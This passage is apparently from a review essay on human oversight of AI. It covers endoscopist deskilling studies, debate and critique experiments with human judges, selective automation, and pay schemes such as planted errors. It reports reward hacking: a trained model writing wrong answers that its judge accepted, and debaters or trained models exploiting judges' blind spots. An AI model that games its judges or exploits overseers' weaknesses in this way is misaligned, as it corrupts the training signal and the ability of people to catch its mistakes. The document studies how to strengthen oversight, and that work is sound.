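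The three-object AI may also have widened the gap between strong and weak participants. Afterwards, the initially stronger half placed 2.6 more objects correctly per minute than the weaker half, while the gap in the group without AI was 1.5. The weaker half had asked for help sooner and more often, yet were more likely to believe they had found a strategy. This evidence is only suggestive, because each half had about 20 people and the researchers report a test of each gap but not of whether the two gaps differ. If the pattern is real, an employer could see no average loss of skill while its weakest overseers fell behind, and asking them how they were doing would not reveal it.

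### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

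In the three months before the endoscopists started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed this result.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, despite the word "deskilling" in the title, because the endoscopists performed nearly as many unaided colonoscopies after the AI was introduced as before. If the AI was responsible, they had more likely become less attentive on days when they worked without its marks on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues similarly assume that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible", but did not measure any of these.

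A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes, and much else changed during this study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the adjustment missed.

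Chance may also have inflated the earlier rate. The highest centre's rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the lowest centre's fell by less than one percentage point, as would be expected if some centres had had an unusually good three months. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, so a few people account for most of the decline.

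Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, a lower rate than they had without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. In an earlier trial, this device raised detection by about a fifth. So whatever lowered detection without AI may also have lowered it with AI. Busier clinics or different patients would do this, and inattention could too if the AI only partly made up for it.

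If using AI does make doctors less careful without it, many trials exaggerate its benefits. In these centres, AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with unaided work in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 points compared with unaided work before AI was introduced. Zhou notes that this criticism applies to earlier trials only if the doctors in their unaided groups had also been using AI.

### Later studies from Norway and Japan

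The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
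| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but the Norwegian results are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

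Both studies could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline disappears after the AI is removed, as we would expect if the endoscopists had lost attention rather than skill. However, the experienced Norwegians found no more growths with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also ignored growths under 5 mm, and the Polish decline may have been mostly in minor ones, since the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

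*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but adds that the research team included developers of the AI system. The study also had no group of endoscopists who never used AI, so gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

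The same problem affects the inexperienced Norwegians, who took the last test about 17 months after the first and might have improved more without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

Taken together, the colonoscopy studies make it look unlikely that a few months of using AI is followed by a large and lasting loss of skill, at least among experts who still do some of the work themselves. A smaller loss, or one that develops over years, remains possible.

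### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone who delegates to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and solve problems, so her skills fade or never develop. In their account, she then approves work she would once have rejected. If developers train later systems on such approvals, those systems learn to produce work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is correct.

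The paper reports no new experiment. As evidence that skills fade, it cites the Polish study, personal accounts from people who found it hard to stay engaged, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. We would expect less brain activity when people do less of the writing, so that finding doesn't by itself show that they have become worse writers. None of this evidence measures how the skill of people who oversee agents changes over time.

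The claim that lost skill would weaken oversight has better support. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill was associated with fixing more of the silent defects, but experience with agents was not. A programmer who forgot how to program would probably become a worse overseer, however much she used agents. The last step, from careless approvals to worse systems, is an inference about training that the paper doesn't demonstrate.

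Mitchell and colleagues also largely equate using an AI with overseeing it. An overseer practises the judgement she needs when she traces an agent's mistake to its source, but not when she approves its work without looking. Whether oversight erodes her skill therefore depends on how she does it, and perhaps on whether she also keeps doing some work unaided, as the paper recommends.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they aren't evidence that it will fail.

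### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would randomly assign experts, or whole clinics, to work with or without AI for at least six months, preferably several years. Everyone would take unaided tests at the start and every couple of months, using recorded cases with known answers. Since both groups would judge the same cases, a difference between them could not be due to changes in patients. The AI group would then stop using the AI and repeat the tests after a day, a month and three months, to show whether any loss was temporary.

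Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor has one period with AI and one without. That design works badly if the effect of AI lasts after it is removed, because doctors who had AI first would carry the effect into their period without it. A trial that assigns separate groups of doctors to work with or without AI avoids this problem.

The tests should also distinguish effort from skill. On a random half of the cases, experts could earn a substantial reward for each error or lesion they found. If the reward closed the gap between the groups, the AI users had been trying less hard. If they still did worse, despite taking as long as the other group and looking in the right places, they had probably lost skill.

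Experts may try harder than usual when they know they are being tested. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed far fewer cancers in a test session than in the clinic. Researchers should therefore also insert some cases with known diagnoses into ordinary unaided work, which is practical for mammograms but not for live colonoscopies.

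## What scalable oversight assumes about its human judges

Researchers can test an expert's diagnoses only if somebody knows the correct ones. Scalable oversight is meant for work where often nobody knows the right answer, such as evaluating a research plan or a large body of code that no person could check well alone. Its designs therefore ask the judge a smaller question than the one the AI answered, and use AI help to make the judge's answer a good guide to the larger question.

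| Design | What the judge reads | What she must decide | What happens if she defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critique | An answer and a list of alleged flaws | Whether the flaws are real, and whether the critic missed any | The critic's mistakes become her verdicts |
| Debate | Arguments from two AIs for rival answers | Which answer survives the other side's objections | There is no single AI to follow, so she may pick the side that sounds better |
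| Divided cases | The cases an AI rater is unsure about, perhaps with its evidence | The whole question | The AI decides the cases it is most likely to get wrong |

A critique can save a judge a lot of work. If she is looking for a bug in 500 lines of code, she can start with the line the critic flags. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that critics sometimes invent flaws, so she still has to check that the bug exists. She also learns little about the lines the critic didn't flag. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that the AI critic CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

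Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't have to find an error herself, but she has to recognise it when the other side points it out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that, in theory, a judge can reach the right decision by inspecting very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex questions. The calculation doesn't cover how hard each part is to assess. If a verdict depends on a few points, a careless reading of one of them could decide the debate.

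### Effort in debate experiments

One experiment put an explicit price on the judge's effort. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate the answers to questions about short stories. The judge could not read the story. She saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and she decided when to stop. Her score was

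log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round.

A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects to lose 0.47 points to her remaining uncertainty. Each further round deducts 0.05 points, so another is worthwhile only if she expects it to reduce that loss by more than about a tenth. At 99.5% she should always stop, because the most she could gain is less than the deduction.

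Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of *consultancies*, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is correct half of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 33% of the mistakes in debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could answer her reasoning. These judges may have made too little effort, but they may also have been overconfident. Judges were overconfident when they felt very sure, and under the scoring rule a judge who feels sure should stop. They had no financial reason to hurry, since they earned an hourly wage whatever their score.

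With GPT-4 as the debater, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used AI debaters but found that debate worked better. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. The judges read transcripts of at most 900 words, and software again verified the quotations. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, and the study took more than a thousand hours of the judges' time.

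Both experiments therefore tested fairly committed people on short texts, with the most tedious checking done for them. A judge who had to open each source herself might skip that step, and then a false quotation would persuade her as well as a real one.

Debate helped less when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain why accuracy began below chance. Judges who abandoned their beliefs and guessed would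 have risen to 50%. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing.

Careful reading also doesn't protect a judge from rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. These tactics moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit.

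The software made judges wait before they could move on from each speech, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. The judges could also earn 50 cents for a correct verdict. Low effort therefore probably doesn't explain the whole shift. However, the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates may contain less effective rhetoric. And because everyone had to read at a reasonable pace, we can't tell from the study how much more the rhetoric would sway a judge who skimmed.

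### When judges know things the model doesn't

In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, participants who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that people don't need an elaborate oversight design. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the factual questions: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

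This strategy can beat the model without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of those questions and 70% of the rest. She answers the 30% herself, copies the model on the others, and gets 79% right. Her nine-point advantage comes entirely from questions that she knows and the model gets wrong. If the model's accuracy rises to 95% on both groups, her advantage shrinks to 1.5 points, and if the model correctly answers every question she knows, the advantage disappears.

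The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. One might expect the opposite if questioning the model had produced their correct answers. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that asking was useless. Participants also answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, so they could not have known the answers beforehand. On these questions, the number of messages made no significant difference.

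Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They chose questions that participants probably could not answer. In both experiments, the model was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, for about seven minutes per question. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and neither group did better than the model.

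Recchia and colleagues' extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that people who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong. They also moved less toward the model's answer overall, so they may have become more sceptical of everything it told them instead of better at spotting its mistakes. Still, in 72 conversations a participant got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had changed its answer, but in 40 the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies.

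In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research, which came to about 16 hours in total. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. People with the suggestions were right on 73% of questions and people without them on 74%, a difference that was not significant. They would have been right on 75% if they had copied GPT-4's answer every time.

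Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. One explained, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no contradiction is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a correct one. A judge who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should become 79% confident. But she would also discover a fifth of the wrong answers, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have given too much weight to what they found.

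Lack of skill explains a good deal of these results, which lack of effort doesn't explain well. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions would help a non-expert reach the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested two simple kinds of help on two-choice questions with lay judges, and that the results provide little evidence about debate over several rounds or about expert judges.

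Recchia and colleagues also note that in the consultancies used in earlier debate experiments, the AI argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who defers to it is right only half of the time. A real assistant usually gives its own best answer, and deferring to that is much harder to beat. They knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method with human judges had outperformed deferring to a leading model's best answer.

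### Evidence helps raters more than verdicts do

Google DeepMind came closer to a positive result by giving people only part of the work. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was accurate. Their AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the same verdict.

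The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right on 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several people on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then used selective automation, giving people only the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%, so using the majority's verdicts for them raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

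Next, they tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of people. The table shows how often individual raters were right with no help and with two of the nine kinds. The 45% figure follows from the others.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
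| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reading two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor misled raters measurably. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the long texts.

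The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept responding the same way, the full explanation would beat the quotations only on sentences where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Selective automation sends people the sentences where the AI is right much less often than that, so a display that works well on a company's average case could do harm on the cases that reach its judges.

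Over-reliance here doesn't seem to come mainly from low effort. Every kind of help made raters take longer. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus of an hour's pay if they were right on at least 80% of their sentences. The bonus slowed raters down further but did not stop the AI's verdicts from misleading them. Without any AI help, raters with the bonus did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% vs. 61.4%, p = 0.049). Extra effort seems to have helped raters who were forming their own view more than those who had already seen the AI's.

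Combining the AI's verdicts on the confident sentences with majority verdicts from people who saw quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that increase probably came from practice, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round with more practised raters, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. By then, the full explanation with the AI's confidence lowered individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which may slightly inflate the result.

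Even at 91.3% accuracy, about 170 verdicts were wrong. The published figures imply that about 125 of these were on sentences the AI had decided alone. More careful raters could not have prevented these errors, because no rater saw those sentences.

### How slack reaches the training data

Suppose a laboratory collects 10,000 verdicts to train a model. An AI assistant proposes each verdict, and a judge confirms or corrects it. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 500 mistakes. Judges who catch 60% of them leave 200 wrong verdicts, and judges who catch 20% leave 400. The laboratory receives 10,000 completed verdicts in both cases, so it can't tell from the total how many mistakes the judges missed.

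If the judges never overturn a correct verdict, every remaining wrong label is a mistake by the assistant that a judge let through. The mistakes therefore cluster where the assistant is weak. For example, if it can't recognise a certain kind of security flaw, most code with that flaw will receive a good label. Random mistakes would do less damage, because a model trained on enough examples can still learn the general rule. But when most examples of one kind are mislabelled in the same way, the model learns the mistake as part of the rule.

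Adding more judges may not help either. Suppose five judges review each verdict and the majority decides. If each has an independent 60% chance of catching any given mistake, the majority catches 68%, and wrong labels fall from 200 to about 159. If each has only a 20% chance, the majority catches about 6%, because three or more judges will rarely object to the same mistake, and wrong labels rise from 400 to about 471.

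A majority vote among judges helps only when a typical judge is right more often than wrong. Voting worked for the debate judges in Carro and colleagues' study, whose majority verdicts improved from 43.1% to 62.5% correct after the debate. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, unaided raters were right on 61.5% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, so a majority would usually do better than one person. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on only about 45% of them, so a majority would tend to make the same mistake as the AI.

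*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why this is a particular problem for debate. If a judge's errors are random, asking enough questions in a debate can correct for them. If she is consistently wrong about certain questions, asking again gives the same wrong answer, and the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Debaters trained to win may instead steer toward the questions she gets wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could then be wrong about most of the questions she is asked in a debate.

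Training can have a similar effect without any debate. Suppose half of a model's 500 mistakes are obvious and half are subtle, and judges catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Training penalises the model for nearly all of its obvious mistakes but rewards it for 175 of the 250 subtle ones. If the model stops making obvious mistakes, the judges will catch only 30% of those that remain, although they work just as hard. They will also find fewer mistakes per hour, which gives them less reason to keep looking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same argument about AI systems that do safety research, whose mistakes would increasingly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

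Google DeepMind has observed a version of this with an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a smaller model, which stayed the same throughout, judged its answer correct. Eventually, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. This happened sooner with a weaker judge.

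A person who skims is in effect a weaker judge, so a model would presumably learn to exploit her sooner too. Nobody has shown this with people. Unlike a fixed AI judge, people may notice that the answers have become strange, but they also get tired.

### Asking less of human judges

Laboratories could respond by relying less on people. Kenton and colleagues' results give this some support. When a second copy of the model criticised each answer before the judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key. An extra round of debate made up for the weaker judge's lower ability.

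But AI judges have weaknesses too. In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite significant. An AI judge may also share blind spots with the model it assesses, especially if the two had similar training. Kenton and colleagues could tell that the model was exploiting its judge only because the mathematics problems had known answers. In fields without known answers, somebody would have to check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts, which would raise the same question about that person's effort.

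Better design can also make human checking easier. Software that confirms a quotation is genuine removes a tedious task without reducing accuracy, and selecting the relevant passages helped Google DeepMind's less practised raters. Such help doesn't always save time, since those raters worked more slowly with it than without it. They may have benefited from spending the extra time reading evidence.

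Laboratories can also measure their judges' accuracy, by comparing verdicts with those of trusted experts on a sample of cases or by planting errors for the judges to catch. They can also give more weight to confident verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had read a debate gave the correct verdict 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100.

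Measurement would also help to settle how long a judge should spend on each verdict, which AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as an open question. More time per verdict means fewer verdicts. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 5% of cases, and judges who take twice as long catch 60% of its mistakes instead of 20%. The laboratory then gets 5,000 verdicts with 100 wrong labels instead of 10,000 with 400. The larger set might still be better for training if the mistakes were random, but they follow the assistant's weaknesses, so the smaller set may well be better.

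### Judging without an answer key

All of these measurements need some cases where the laboratory knows the right answer. Jain and colleagues warn that such cases will become harder to collect as AI improves, and that some fields, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. A reader of AISI's post asked how anyone could verify a judge's error rate on questions without known answers. One suggestion in reply was to put more resources into some questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time. That works if the experts put in the effort and if more effort would reveal the answer.

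When an AI assistant proposes verdicts, selecting judges for their agreement with one another could favour those who defer to the assistant without checking. Khan and colleagues selected their judges partly by agreement, to avoid relying on known answers. This was reasonable in a debate, where judges had no single AI verdict to copy. With an assistant, two judges who always defer agree on every case. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and two careful judges each catch 60% of its mistakes independently, they disagree on 2.4% of cases, so they would rank lower on agreement.

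Without an answer key, an employer can't pay a judge for accuracy and may not notice when she stops trying. She then keeps checking mostly because she wants to get the answer right or takes pride in her work. The freelancers who spent 16 hours on research without beating GPT-4 show that these motives can't replace knowledge. The motives matter most for experts who could recognise a mistake if they looked for it. For example, a security researcher reviewing an AI's code might find a hidden flaw in an hour or approve the code in a minute. If nobody else can tell whether the flaw is there, she earns the same for either review, but the quick one rewards the model for writing flawed code.

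## Paying overseers to check

An employer could try to get the security researcher's hour-long review by paying for results. But when an AI is right on 99% of cases, most of that money rewards the AI's work. A reviewer who earns $2 for every correct final answer makes $1,980 on 1,000 cases if she approves everything unread, and only $20 more if she reads all 1,000 outputs and corrects every error.

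Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they expect some firms to delay adopting better AI, to let the AI work alone and accept its failures, or to choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Firms may do this even where a person and a good AI together would do best. Cachon says in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models a similar effect. In the model, a better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to keep the worker trying.

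### The price of a correct answer

Yin and colleagues use a simple case in which effort e catches a share e of the AI's errors and costs the reviewer e²/2, in the same units as her pay. If she earns R for each correct final answer and the AI is wrong with probability p, her expected payoff per case is

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

More effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e, so she chooses e = Rp. To get her to catch half of the errors (e = 0.5), the employer has to offer R = 0.5/p, which is 5 when the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, 50 when it is wrong on 1%, and 500 when it is wrong on 0.1%. Her effort costs her only 0.125 per case, but the employer pays R on nearly every case because nearly every answer is right. At the 0.1% error rate, her checking prevents one error per 2,000 cases, so the employer spends about a million units for each error prevented.

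Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and the worker is indifferent to risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. For more complicated rules based on accuracy, they prove a weaker bound for the same kind of worker, which grows with log(1/p). This bound also has no upper limit, but it only triples as p falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the linear bound grows a hundredfold.

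Both results assume that pay can't be negative. With an AI that is wrong on 1% of cases, a fine of 50 for each missed error would produce the same effort as a reward of 50 for each correct answer. A wage of about 0.38 per case would cover the expected fines and the effort. But a single missed error would cost the reviewer her wages for more than 130 cases, and few people would accept such a job.

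The proof of the weaker bound also assumes that one pay rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by paying only for batches with no remaining errors. With an error rate of 1%, a prize of about 82 for each clean batch of 100 cases also produces effort of 0.5, and costs about 0.5 per case instead of 50. With a rate of 0.1%, a prize of about 824 for each clean batch of 1,000 does the same. But the employer then has to find out whether every case in the batch is right, which may take more work than the review itself.

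Bastani and Cachon would reduce the cost by using an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and its errors could be anywhere, the employer must pay about 50 per case to get effort of 0.5. If all of its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the cases, it is wrong on 10% of those. The employer can then offer 5 per correct answer on that tenth and nothing extra on the rest. This averages less than 0.5 per case overall and catches as many errors.

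That saving depends on people knowing where the AI is weak. Cachon calls this a "third skill", separate from reviewing an AI's output and from fixing it. But the Wharton summary describes modern AI tools as failing rarely but unpredictably. Training on human verdicts could make this worse, since it tends to remove the mistakes that people can already spot.

### Paying for errors caught

An employer can also stop paying for the answers that the AI got right. Yin and colleagues propose doing this with planted errors. The employer makes the AI's output deliberately wrong on a random share ρ of cases and pays a bonus b for each one that the reviewer corrects. She can't tell which cases these are, so she has to check them all with the same care. Her expected bonus is ρbe, and she chooses

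e = ρb,

whatever the AI's own error rate. With 5% of cases planted and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors, so the employer pays an average of 0.25 per case.

Ordinary spot checks don't work this way, because the AI has usually got the sampled case right. If the employer checks a random 5% of cases and pays only for correct answers among them, the reward must be 1,000 when the error rate is 1%, and the average cost is again about 50 per case. Checking fewer cases reduces the employer's verification work but not the average pay. Test questions with known answers have the same weakness if the AI answers them as usual. Paying reviewers to agree with one another does too, since they can all accept the AI's answer.

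Paying a bounty for each real error corrected would also avoid the collapse. Yin and colleagues' proofs don't cover this scheme, because the bounty depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final answer is right. The table compares the cost of getting an effort level of 0.5 under each scheme.

| The employer pays for | Size of reward when the AI is wrong on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of cases | Average pay per case |
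|---|---|---|
| Each correct final answer | 5, 50, 500 | 4.75, 49.75, 499.75 |
| Each clean batch of 10, 100 or 1,000 cases | 7.9, 82, 824 | about 0.5 |
| Each real error corrected | 5, 50, 500 | 0.25 |
| Each planted error corrected (5% of cases) | 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 |

A bounty on real errors costs no more on average than planting errors, and the employer has to verify only the errors that the reviewer reports. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would collect the bounty about once in 2,000 cases, whereas she would collect a bonus for catching a planted error about once in 40. The employer would also have to raise the bounty each time the AI improved, and would never learn how many errors the reviewer had missed.

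Planted errors don't make checking more useful. The bonuses come to 250 per 1,000 cases whether the AI is wrong on 1% of them or 0.1%, but the reviewer catches about five real errors at the higher rate and, on average, half an error at the lower rate. An employer still has to decide whether catching those errors is worth the money.

Yin and colleagues' full method also chooses which cases to send to people. In simulations with data from an election survey and from protein research, it cut the cost of equally precise estimates by roughly 70% to 80%. The human reviewers were simulated too, and responded to bonuses exactly as the model assumes, so the results don't show that real people would respond that way.

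The model also leaves out false alarms. On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer could reverse every answer without reading it, correct every planted error, and collect 0.5 per case, twice what honest checking would bring. To prevent this, the employer could add cases where the AI is known to be right and deduct money if she overturns them. If there were as many of these cases as planted errors, and the deduction were as large as the bonus, reversing every answer would earn her nothing.

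### Fake bombs in airport luggage

Airports have long used planted errors. Software called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, she learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, she checks the scan again without it. European Union rules require more training for screeners who find too few of the fakes, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

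Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found the items in 79% of these tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a pass rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

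These results support using planted errors to measure vigilance, but they don't show that planted errors improve it, because every screener saw them. In the laboratory, inserted targets did help people find rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggests that this happens because people come to expect more targets, not because they get feedback. It also suggests that the inserted targets must share features with the real ones.

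Realistic fakes are hard to make. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged 34% unrealistic. Some fake weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places a terrorist would be unlikely to choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

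Unrealistic planted errors could also hide a fall in effort. Suppose that in the earlier scheme, with 5% of cases planted and a bonus of 10, half of the planted errors are so crude that the reviewer notices them without trying. Only the other half reward effort, so she reduces hers from 0.5 to 0.25. She now catches 62.5% of the planted errors, up from 50%, so the employer sees a better score and pays more in bonuses. But she catches only 25% of the real errors, down from 50%.

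At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners' scores on the fakes rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise images that stayed in use for a long time. The airport reported replacing at least 10% of the images every year. The average score was also higher on the fakes than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of fake threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones.

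Reviewers who see many planted errors may also start to think of all errors as tests. If 5% of an AI's outputs contain planted errors and 1% of the rest contain real ones, about five in six of the errors a reviewer sees are planted. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where a screener who raises the alarm and learns that the threat wasn't planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests with real items, so that screeners expect real threats too.

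### Where planted errors are hard to use

The airport software removes a fake bomb before it can cause a delay or an evacuation. Other employers need an equally reliable way to intercept planted errors. If a radiologist misses a bleed that the hospital deliberately left unmarked, someone has to correct the report before a doctor acts on it. Using an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis would be safer, provided she can't tell it from a new patient's. Planting a harmful action by an AI agent is riskier, because the system has to block the action if the user approves it.

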